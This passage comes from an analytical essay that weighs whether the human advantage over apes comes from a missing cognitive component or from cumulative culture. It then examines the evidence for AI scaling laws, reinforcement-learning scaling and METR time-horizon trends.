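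Human experimenters ran all the social tasks, which gave an advantage to the children, who had spent their lives with people. In 2011 Jamie Russell and colleagues gave much the same tasks to apes with different upbringings. Apes raised in close contact with people did considerably better at the communication tasks than apes from ordinary captive groups. At least part of the gap between apes and children is therefore due to rearing, and we don't know how much would remain if both were raised the same way.

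Apes also have some of the social understanding that this theory requires. Luke Townrow and Krupenye reported in 2025 that three bonobos, including Kanzi, pointed to a hidden treat sooner and more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. The bonobos adjusted their communication to what the partner knew. However, the partner would give them the treat, so they had a selfish reason to point. Tomasello's claim is mainly about informing others for their benefit or for the sake of doing something together, and the experiment didn't test that.

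If apes understand a good deal about other minds but seldom want to share what they know, then the missing component may be a motive. A change in motivation could need less new brain machinery than a grammar would. It could also have large effects, since a child who wants to copy adults and be part of what they are doing will learn far more from them. (Whether copying and teaching are enough to explain the growth of human culture is a separate question.)

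### Memory for sequences

Language, planning and copying an action all depend on getting things in the right order. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2017), in *Memory for stimulus sequences*, proposed that other animals are bad at all three because they don't accurately remember the order of arbitrary events. This difference would be small and specific, but it would occur early in thinking, so any ability that uses the order of events would suffer.

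One study compiled 108 experiments on how well 14 species of birds and mammals distinguish sequences of stimuli. In a typical experiment, a pigeon gets food for pecking after a red light followed by a green one, but not after green then red, or the same colour twice. In one experiment, pigeons took about 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85 percent accuracy, while people doing the same task passed 95 percent within 25 trials. Pigeons had more trouble with sequences that ended alike. They quickly learned to distinguish the sequence BAB from AAA, but after some 2,000 trials they had hardly begun to distinguish it from AAB, which has the same last two items.

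Ghirlanda and colleagues explain this by supposing that an animal retains only a fading trace of each stimulus. The trace m grows towards 1 at the rate r_up(1 − m) while the stimulus is present and shrinks at the rate r_down·m while it is absent. The animal doesn't store the order of the stimuli, so it can distinguish two sequences only if they leave different combinations of traces.

Suppose, for illustration, that a stimulus closes 80 percent of the gap between its trace and 1 while it is on the screen, and that the trace then halves while another stimulus is there. After A then B, the trace of A has risen to 0.8 and fallen to 0.4, while that of B is 0.8. If we plot the two traces as a point on a graph, we can calculate how far each of the other sequences is from AB:

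| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| BA | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| AA | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |

An animal with this kind of memory should find it hardest to tell AB from BB, easier to tell it from BA, and easiest to tell it from AA. Animals do show this order of difficulty. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percent. An animal that remembered which stimulus came first and which second would find none of the three comparisons especially hard, and people showed no great difference among them.

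The 2017 analysis did not include great apes. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, tested four bonobos, who had to press one button after AB and another after AA, BA or BB. After an average of 2,370 trials, the group was still close to chance. Five students averaged 79 percent after about 22 trials. Over the whole experiment, one bonobo, Kanzi, got between 61 and 63 percent of trials right on each sequence, while the other three scored below 50 percent on most sequences. Scores could fall below chance because the program repeated any trial an ape got wrong and counted the repeats, so an ape that kept pressing the same button accumulated errors. The scores may therefore partly measure how persistently the apes repeated a response. A separate test of whether bonobos use fading traces was uninformative, so the study supports the claim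 that apes are bad at sequences more strongly than it supports fading traces as the reason.

Reindl and colleagues thought the task might make no sense to an ape, because the order of two colours has nothing to do with which button gives food. They designed one in which the order had a physical effect. An experimenter put a ball of paper towel and a piece of food into an opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the ape could have the food. If the food went in first, it fell through into a closed box. None of the three chimpanzees who completed the planned 300 trials met the criterion for success, but one met it after 324. No chimpanzee completed the comparison version, in which the order predicted the reward without causing it, so the experiment can't show that the physical connection helped them. The connection clearly helped children aged 3 to 11, who averaged 78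 percent with it and 52 percent without it. Without it, children did not do well until they were 11.

Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025), in *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, point out that the monkeys never got past the training and that nearly all the chimpanzees failed. Reindl and colleagues say that they have not refuted the hypothesis, but that earlier studies exaggerated the gap. I give no weight to one chimpanzee's success, because the task can be solved by remembering only whether the tube is blocked, not the order in which things went in. The results from children are more damaging to the hypothesis. If people are born with a special memory for sequences, it is odd that ten-year-olds can't apply it to a sequence of two items. They can obviously remember two items in order, so their trouble must be working out that the order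 matters, and apes may have the same trouble.

There is also direct evidence that monkeys remember sequences. The baboons in Cantlon and Piantadosi's account could repeat three or four locations in order. *The Lifetime of Sequential Memory Traces in the Absence of Language* found that monkeys kept their memory of a repeated sequence even when many random sequences came in between. Supporters of the sequence hypothesis distinguish perceiving a sequence from performing one, since an animal can learn a chain of actions by letting each step prompt the next. The distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the hypothesis. An ape that can perform a long series of steps has some of what planning requires, even if it is poor at remembering sequences of coloured lights.

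In *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026) taught two macaques and the bonobo Kanzi to touch a rounded shape, then a squared one, then a pointed one. They then replaced one of the three with an ambiguous shape. People who see a half-rounded, half-squared shape in the rounded shape's place tend to classify it as rounded afterwards, much as we take "book" to be a verb in "book a place". The animals' classifications did not depend on the ambiguous shape's place in the sequence. They had learned the order well enough to perform it much better than chance, but did not use it to interpret what they saw. This supports the idea that humans treat order differently, and suggests that the difference may lie in how they use order rather than in whether they remember it.

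### One ability, several abilities or differences of degree

These candidates overlap so much that they could be one ability under several names. Ghirlanda and colleagues argue that language, imitation, planning and understanding what other people know all require an accurate record of order. In another commentary on Penn and colleagues, Halford, Phillips and Wilson (2008) proposed that the "missing link" is the capacity to attach mental symbols to things in the world and rearrange those symbols at will. This capacity would help with syntax, analogies and sequences, since each involves keeping track of which item fills which position. It would do less to explain why children want to show things to other people.

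The abilities also appear at different ages. At two and a half, children do far better than apes on social tasks, but most can't yet pass a relational matching test, and they have trouble with arbitrary sequences for many more years. The tests differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the abilities are separate. Brain damage provides stronger evidence. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who had lost so much grammar that they could not reliably tell who had done what to whom in a simple sentence, but could still solve arithmetic problems with nested brackets. In adults, then, the ability to do nested arithmetic can survive a severe loss of grammar, though both abilities may have developed from the same source in childhood.

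Alternatively, the abilities may be separate but depend on each other. Gentner and Christie (2008) think relational reasoning and language form a feedback loop. A child uses analogy to work out how a new phrase is like a familiar one, and words for relations, such as "same" or "above", then make further analogies easier to notice. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, suggests the gap Penn and colleagues describe may come from external symbols rather than a difference in the brain. Shared intentionality would also contribute to the loop, since children learn words largely by working out what someone is trying to show them.

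If this is right, the abilities are complements, and it may be a mistake to look for the one that made us human. Whichever came last would have had the largest visible effect, so it would look like a missing gear even if it was no more important than the others. Each must also have been useful before the rest were complete. For example, a pair of calls that warns of a snake is useful without grammar.

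The remaining possibility is that humans merely have more of what apes have. For each proposed ability, at least one animal has now shown some sign of it, though animals usually need hundreds or thousands of trials where people need a few dozen. This pattern fits a difference of degree, but it also fits an animal that lacks the human mechanism and slowly finds another way to get the food. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the task after the animal has learned it, as they did when they reduced the baboons' displays from 16 pictures to two. An animal that relies on a workaround should then fail, while one with a weaker version of the human ability should get only a little worse.

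Few apes have taken such tests, and the same ones appear repeatedly. Kanzi took part in the studies of spoken sentences, pointing, pretence, sequence memory and ambiguous shapes. He often did better than other bonobos, so uncertainty about how much his upbringing helped him affects all of these results. He died in 2025, so researchers can't test him further.

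## Cumulative culture as the source of human success

People learn most of what they can do from others. A physicist who designs a reactor relies on mathematics, metallurgy and measurements that thousands of people worked out over centuries, and she couldn't have worked them out alone, however good her brain was. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skills that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. If it accounts for most of the human advantage, as Pope argues, then human achievements are weak evidence that ape brains lack a component that human brains have.

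Hanson had given much the same answer in 2011, when Yudkowsky used the comparison with chimpanzees in their debate. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he wrote that the key human advantage was accumulating insights through culture. Chimpanzees have some culture too, but he thought culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. Language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for what they learned. In Hanson's view, this explains why humans dominate without a large advantage in brain architecture.

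Yudkowsky had also pointed out that chimpanzees can't work as scientists. Hanson answered that many people can't either, and that nobody has reason to think they lack a special component. This comparison is unconvincing, because nearly everyone learns a language as a child and no ape has learned more than a small part of one. His point about science is stronger. He argued that science needed enough people in contact with one another, rather than a change in the brain, and he suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they were too small.

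Hanson did not say how much support is enough. Language is the most important item on his list, and if it required a new mechanism in the brain, human success involved both a cultural threshold and a missing gear.

### Feedback between culture and genes

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives a fuller account in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*. Once a group knows how to cook, hunt and make special tools, its members gain more from being good learners. Natural selection then favours larger brains and better social learning, so the group's knowledge grows, and good learners gain even more.

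This loop is hard to start. A large brain uses a lot of energy, and what an animal can learn by itself in one lifetime is of limited benefit. A larger brain is worth the energy only if there is already a stock of knowledge to absorb, but building that stock takes larger brains. Henrich suggests that our ancestors got past this problem when they came down from the trees. On the ground they had their hands free, could find tools that others had left behind, and had to live in larger groups because of predators. Larger groups made lasting pair bonds more worthwhile. Children then grew up among more relatives, who could feed them through a long childhood and teach them more. Henrich calls this account speculative.

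*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) describes a simulation with the same trap. When the simulated animals started out learning a great deal from each other, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions, as long as copying accuracy was above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they started out learning mostly by themselves, which is more plausible, accuracy had to be close to 1. According to the paper, its assumptions were unfavourable to social learning and may have exaggerated this result, but the result would help explain why many animals learn from each other and few accumulate culture.

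Henrich also claims that without their stock of cultural knowledge, individual people would not be much more intelligent than apes. The toddlers who did no better than chimpanzees on physical tasks fit this claim, but the children who learned the odd-one-out test far faster fit it less well. His own theory is also a reason to doubt the claim, because a loop that selects for better learners over hundreds of thousands of years should produce individuals who learn better.

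### How accurately people copy

When people already copy a skill accurately, a small gain in accuracy can make the skill last much longer. Suppose that each person who has the skill shows it to one learner, who copies it correctly with probability p. The expected number of people who have the skill before someone fails to learn it is 1 + p + p² + p³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore doubles the average length of the chain from 10 people to 20. Ngo uses this example in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and bases it on *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012). Raising p from 0.50 to 0.55 lengthens the chain only from 2 people to about 2.2.

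If people sometimes improve what they copy, doubling the length of a chain can push a skill past a threshold. Suppose that each person who learns a version of a skill has a one in 15 chance of devising a better one, and that each better version starts its own chain. With ten people per chain, each version leads to 10/15, or 0.67, better versions on average, so the improvements die out. With twenty people per chain, it leads to 1.33, and the improvements can continue indefinitely. The learners in the second case differ only in making half as many mistakes, which is enough to raise the average above one, the same kind of threshold that Fermi's pile crossed.

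Lewis and Laland simulated cultures that each began with two simple traits out of a possible ten and then went through 5,000 events. Each event was the invention of another simple trait, the combination of two existing traits, or the modification or loss of one. Less accurate copying means more frequent losses, so the researchers varied the share of events that were losses from 0.2 to 0.7. Culture accumulated only when this share was 0.5 or lower, and accumulation rose sharply when the share fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Taken alone, the loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in how cumulative the cultures became. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of invention had no significant effect.

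The exact position of the threshold means little, because every event in the main simulation was either a gain or a loss, so the two balance at a loss rate of 0.5 by definition. With a loss rate of 0.4, a culture gains six traits for every four it loses and can have about 1,000 after 5,000 events. However, Lewis and Laland also ran simulations that varied all the rates independently, and the loss rate still mattered most. A larger problem is that they knew of no data on how accurately any species typically copies in nature, so nobody could say which animals were near a threshold.

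These results give some support to Ngo's suggestion that culture benefits an animal only once its other abilities are good enough, since better memory or attention would reduce copying errors.

### How many people learn from each other

Even poor copiers can accumulate culture if there are enough of them, because someone may improve on the original by luck. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how many learners this takes. In his model, N people all try to copy the most skilled member of their group, for example the best maker of fishing nets. Most end up worse than the expert, typically by an amount α. Their results vary because they guess, experiment and make different mistakes, and β measures this spread. The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners surpass the expert, and the next generation copies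 the best of them.

The average change in skill per generation is then

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many attempts and copying the best one. Skill neither grows nor shrinks when the two cancel, which happens at a critical number of learners:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

Mesoudi's *Model 9*, an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, compares a simpler skill, with α/β at 7, and a more complex one, with α/β at 9. If β is 1, the formulas give these results:

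| Skill | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler (α = 7) | 616 | +2.1 | +0.5 |
| More complex (α = 9) | 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.5 |

If the group shrinks from 5,000 learners to 1,000, people keep improving the simpler skill but gradually lose the complex one. More accurate copying and more learners can substitute for each other. Making a skill easier to copy, so that α/β falls from 9 to 7, helps it survive as much as having seven times as many learners.

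Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians lost tools and skills after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By his account, they had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Bone tools had become rarer from about 8,000 years ago and then disappeared. He estimated that only 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could have learned any one craft, and he blamed the losses on this small number, not on any difference in ability.

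Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his historical evidence. People in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and studies of hunter-gatherers don't show that everyone copies the most skilled person. In simulations where people copy only their own parents, or whatever is most common, population size has no effect on skill. Henrich had calculated that learning mostly from parents would slow the change without moving the threshold, but only if people still copied the best person some of the time. The Tasmanian record also fits his account poorly. The Tasmanians stopped making bone points, which only required breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough, but they kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make.

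Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology, six found no effect of population size. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) also reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does. Defenders of Henrich's view reply that what matters is how many people learn from each other, which a census of one group measures poorly because neighbouring groups often learn from each other too. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test on prehistoric societies, because nobody can count how many people in them learned from each other.

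Laboratory results give more support to the idea that population size matters. Researchers have had chains of volunteers make paper airplanes, baskets or hand-axes, each learning from earlier volunteers. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* (2024), improvements are more likely to accumulate with teaching or language, and in groups that are larger or only partly connected. So population size can matter, but the evidence that it caused the great changes of prehistory is weak. The argument from copying accuracy doesn't depend on population size.

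### Puzzle boxes, bees and chimpanzees

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Lewis Dean, Rachel Kendal and their colleagues (2012) tested what cumulative culture requires by giving three species the same three-stage puzzle box. Sliding a door uncovered a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial gave access to the best one. The apes and monkeys could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, and the children could win increasingly attractive stickers.

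Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the last stage within two and a half hours. Of 33 chimpanzees in four groups, one reached it after 30 hours and four others reached the second stage. The researchers then trained a chimpanzee in each of four more groups to open the box completely, but this hardly helped the others. None of the capuchin monkeys reached the last stage in 53 hours, and two reached the second.

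The children treated the box as a shared task. They instructed each other 23 times, for example by saying which button to push, and gave away stickers they had won 215 times. No ape or monkey voluntarily gave away any food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction or gifts, or had mostly copied others. Dean and colleagues also tested four rival explanations, including that animals stop trying because others steal their rewards. The animals that lost the most to theft did better, presumably because they had won more rewards for others to take.

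The researchers concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity together make cumulative culture possible, but they had not tested children alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children’s cumulative cultural learning* and found that children can reach the last stage without any social support. The box's solution is therefore not too difficult for one child to invent, and the help that children received may have been useful but not necessary. The original experiment still shows how much more readily young children share what they know. The primatologist Victoria Horner told Discover, in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, that the experiment didn't show that chimpanzees totally lack cumulative culture.

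Two experiments from 2024 tested more carefully what an animal could invent alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box with sugar water under a lid. A bee had to push aside a blue tab, which earned no reward, before it could push a red tab and turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. The researchers could teach bees to push the blue tab only by temporarily hiding a reward under it.

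They then paired an untrained bee with a trained one 15 times. Five of the untrained bees learned to open the box, although they never got a reward for the first step. All five had watched their partner squeeze past both tabs in one continuous movement. Another five had partners that used two separate pushes, and none of them learned to open it. The skill was fragile, since only two of the learners went on to open ten or more boxes by themselves. Still, the result contradicts the common view that only humans can learn from others what they could not have discovered by trial and error.

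van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, report the same ability in chimpanzees. There seem to be limits to it, because in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023), four chimpanzees failed to pick up those skills in six different teaching conditions. Four captive adults are too few to represent a species.

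Learning a skill that is too hard to invent is therefore probably not unique to humans. But in both successful experiments, people had invented the skill and trained the first animal, so neither shows a species building up such a skill on its own. Animals can make small cumulative improvements. For example, pairs of homing pigeons find better routes if an experimenter keeps replacing one member with a newcomer. But a single pigeon could in principle have found the same route, and *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) reproduces the effect with simple simulated navigators that have no sophisticated communication or thought.

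Human culture still stands out because it has no obvious limit and ideas from one field end up in another. People also teach almost anything, whereas the few animals that teach do so for a single skill. People sometimes discover new principles as well as refining old ones. A spear-thrower is a lever, while a bow stores energy in bent wood, so nobody could arrive at a bow just by improving spear-throwers.

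### Inheriting culture and adding to it

A slight improvement in copying could carry a culture over the threshold for much larger benefits. An archaeologist might mistake the result for evidence of a new component in the brain.

Something must have made copying more accurate, though, and it could have been a single new component, such as grammar or the motive to share attention and goals. Cultural explanations are compatible with such a component, but they weaken the inference that it must have been large or that it made individuals much better at reasoning.

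A language model starts past the threshold. It learns from text in which people have recorded much of what they know, and its developer can copy the finished model exactly, so p is 1. No ancestor of the model had to evolve teaching, language or trust. The bumblebees similarly acquired a skill from outside their species without having built it up themselves. If accumulated knowledge is the main human advantage, then a model with no special gear could gain a large share of it by learning from text, and the long delay before humans took off would give no reason to expect a similar delay in AI.

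The inheritance is incomplete because some knowledge never gets into text. Henrich describes how the people of Tierra del Fuego made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps, with seven tools and four kinds of wood. Someone could write down the steps, but learning to straighten a gnarled branch probably takes practice beside someone who knows how. Much of what an experienced employee knows about a workplace also never gets written down.

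Inheriting knowledge is different from adding to it. In Henrich's formula, if everyone copied the expert perfectly, α and β would both be zero and skill would never improve. In Lewis and Laland's model, cumulative culture required some combination or modification of traits as well as low losses. Improvement takes variation, a way to recognize the better variants, and a way to keep them. Language models can produce enormous numbers of variants. Recognizing the good ones is easy when a program can score them, but much harder in tasks like managing a company. Keeping them currently depends on saving notes or training a later model.

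Some kinds of addition to culture may need a separate ability, while others may not. The laboratory chains can improve a design even when nobody in them understands why it works, as long as people copy the successful versions. This suggests that refinement needs little beyond good copying, some variation and a reliable score, all of which AI has in some fields. Combining known ideas should also suit a system that has read about them. It is less clear that these abilities are enough to discover a new principle. Completely new invention made no difference in Lewis and Laland's simulation, but they had ruled out inventing anything complex from scratch, so their result can't show that such inventions are unimportant.

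Researchers could study cumulative culture in AI models by having copies of a model work in a chain, each starting from what the last one wrote, and comparing the result with that of a single copy given the same total computing power. If the chain soon stopped improving while a similar chain of people kept improving, the model would lack something people have that it had not learned from their writing.

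## The case that scaling existing methods is enough

If a chain of AI copies stopped improving, that would suggest a missing mechanism, but a larger model trained the same way might get further. According to the scaling hypothesis, models would keep getting further as they grew, and scaling known methods is enough to produce general intelligence. For this to be true, a model's error must fall predictably with scale, lower error must require more general abilities, and people must be able to afford the scale that general intelligence needs.

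### Content, hardware and general methods

Hanson held part of this view in 2011, shortly before neural networks came to dominate the field. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, he argued that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation. Yudkowsky admired the architecture of Doug Lenat's program Eurisko, but Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of mental content, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Hanson added that experienced AI researchers regard most new architectures as rearrangements of old ones.

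In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, agreed that hardware matters but argued against building human knowledge into AI programs. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he described how researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and more general methods that could use more computing power then overtook them. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. He thought the contents of minds were too complex to build in by hand, so researchers should build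 only the methods that can discover them.

Lenat's Cyc is the kind of hand-built project that Sutton warns against. A language model fits both Sutton's and Hanson's advice better, because it has the vast content that Hanson wanted but learned it from text.

*The Bitter Lesson* doesn't show that today's methods are enough. The methods that succeeded in Sutton's examples were once new, and the vision systems he praises rely on convolution, a designed feature that applies the same small filter across a whole image. His examples do suggest that if AI is missing a component, it is probably a general way of searching or learning, not a module full of facts about space or objects.

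*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern prompted by GPT-3, distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks. Sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. The weak version, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers still have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, although each piece can then scale. Several components could therefore still be missing.

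Gwern also thought that an older design, the recurrent network, would probably have worked in place of the transformer but needed more compute. If so, the transformer greatly reduced the compute needed for these abilities but wasn't essential to them.

### The scaling law

The best-known formula for how error falls with scale comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

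L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word isn't always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

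The 2022 values, before rounding, were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. A tenfold rise in N divides the size penalty by 10^0.3392, or 2.18, and a tenfold rise in D divides the data penalty by 10^0.2849, or 1.93. The formula therefore gives these losses:

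| Model | Size penalty | Data penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| 10 times the parameters and tokens | 0.039 | 0.074 | 1.806 |
| 100 times the parameters and tokens | 0.018 | 0.038 | 1.750 |

The first tenfold increase in both parameters and training data lowers the total loss by only 6 percent, but it halves the avoidable part, from 0.227 to 0.113. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 14.6 to 16.4 percent, while a perfect predictor would reach 18.4 percent. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so this step takes a hundred times as much compute. The next hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by half as much.

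The constants are less certain than their four decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the 2022 values fitted them badly. The program that fitted the equation had stopped too early, and rounding β to 0.28 in the published text made the fit worse. They estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the same tenfold rise lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.886 and the avoidable part by 56 percent.

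The law kept the same form after this correction, but E rose by 0.12, which is more than the first hundredfold increase in compute reduced the loss in the original calculation. So the formula predicts the next improvement better than it predicts how much is left to learn. E also depends on the text used. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the equation to a different collection of web pages and obtained an E of about 1.87.

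Dividing compute better between parameters and training data can also lower a model's loss. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about as much compute as Chinchilla, but had four times as many parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the 2022 values, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.967, about 0.046 higher than Chinchilla's. That difference is two fifths of the improvement expected from a hundredfold increase in compute, and Chinchilla achieved it without a new component.

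The law's form holds for more than one kind of model. Diffusion language models fill in a passage over several rounds of revision instead of writing it from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that the same equation describes them, with similar exponents, although these models need more data for a given amount of compute.

Long extrapolations are riskier. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the equation matches the original data well when researchers fit it to all the data. When they fit it only to small training runs and use it to predict large ones, the predictions get worse as the gap in compute grows. So there is very good evidence that error will fall with more scale, but only moderate evidence for exactly how far.

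### Whether lower error requires general ability

As part of the argument for scaling, Gwern traces how a model improves as it learns to predict text one character at a time. When the model guesses at random, its loss, a measure of prediction error, is 8 bits per character. Learning that "e" is more common than "z" cuts this to about 5, and learning which words exist cuts it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains become tiny. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

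People predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argues that removing a model's last errors to reach that level would require knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, remembering which characters in a story are dead, and following the schemes of a dozen dinner guests.

This argument had never quite convinced Gwern, because a model might need more text than exists, spend all its capacity on memorizing facts, or have an architecture that can't learn abstraction. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to. He calculated that its loss was half that of GPT-2, 1.73 against 3.3, but he seems to have mixed two units. The 3.3 is in bits, while the formula behind the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. Converted to the same units as the 1.73, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3's was a quarter lower. The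 mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because it means a smaller fall in loss came with the same new abilities.

The most useful objection came from a blogger who accepted nearly all of this. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, agreed that loss would keep falling and that perfect prediction of text would require a large share of all human abilities, but suggested that most of the abilities that matter might lie in the last small part of the avoidable loss, and that reaching them might take a hundred further tenfold increases in scale. As evidence, nost pointed out that GPT-3, given a few examples of each task, did about as well on many language tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on those tasks. Either the tests failed to measure most of what GPT-3 could do, or its extra size had added little.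 nost expected larger models to make existing strengths more reliable without adding fundamentally new ones.

That expectation looks wrong, because later models do much that GPT-2 could not do at all, including writing large working programs. But besides lowering the loss in those years, developers trained models to reason and gave them tools, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement supports nost's opponents.

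### Scaling practice and thinking time

Developers can also scale reinforcement learning. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a debate between an invented sceptic and believer. The sceptic complained that nobody had shown reinforcement learning to increase a language model's underlying abilities. The believer replied that once a model gets a long proof right one time in a hundred, training can reward that attempt, and the success rate will climb.

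The believer was largely right about tasks that software can check. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 overview, credits training on such tasks with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. It adds that models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining and struggle in open-ended situations where no move is clearly right.

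Researchers know less about how reinforcement learning scales than about how pretraining does. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that they could often predict the curve from smaller runs. Performance eventually levelled off, at a height that differed between training recipes. More compute could therefore improve results only up to a recipe's limit, and researchers needed a better recipe to exceed it.

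Inference compute helps most when a program can check the answer. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. With 300 attempts, it is about 95 percent. A checker can then pick out a successful attempt. Without one, somebody has to search the 300 attempts for one that works.

Time horizons give a rough idea of how much written reasoning contributes. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes when it was prevented from writing out any reasoning, and that horizons measured this way have doubled about once a year since 2019. Models that can reason and use tools have horizons of many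 hours on software tasks, and these have recently doubled about every four months. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply a horizon by 8 and the faster rate by 512.

The two measurements use different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that larger base networks account for only part of the recent gains. The slower trend may also have sped up since. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 benchmarks it took, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and that the suite no longer had enough hard tasks to measure Astra well.

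*METR time horizons now 10x/year* links the faster growth to reinforcement learning and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A developer that uses 1 percent of its training compute for reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten without using much more compute overall. Once reinforcement learning takes up half of the training compute, the amount used for it can grow only slightly faster than the total.

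### What the capability trends show

The time-horizon measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, times them, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans take. The model's horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

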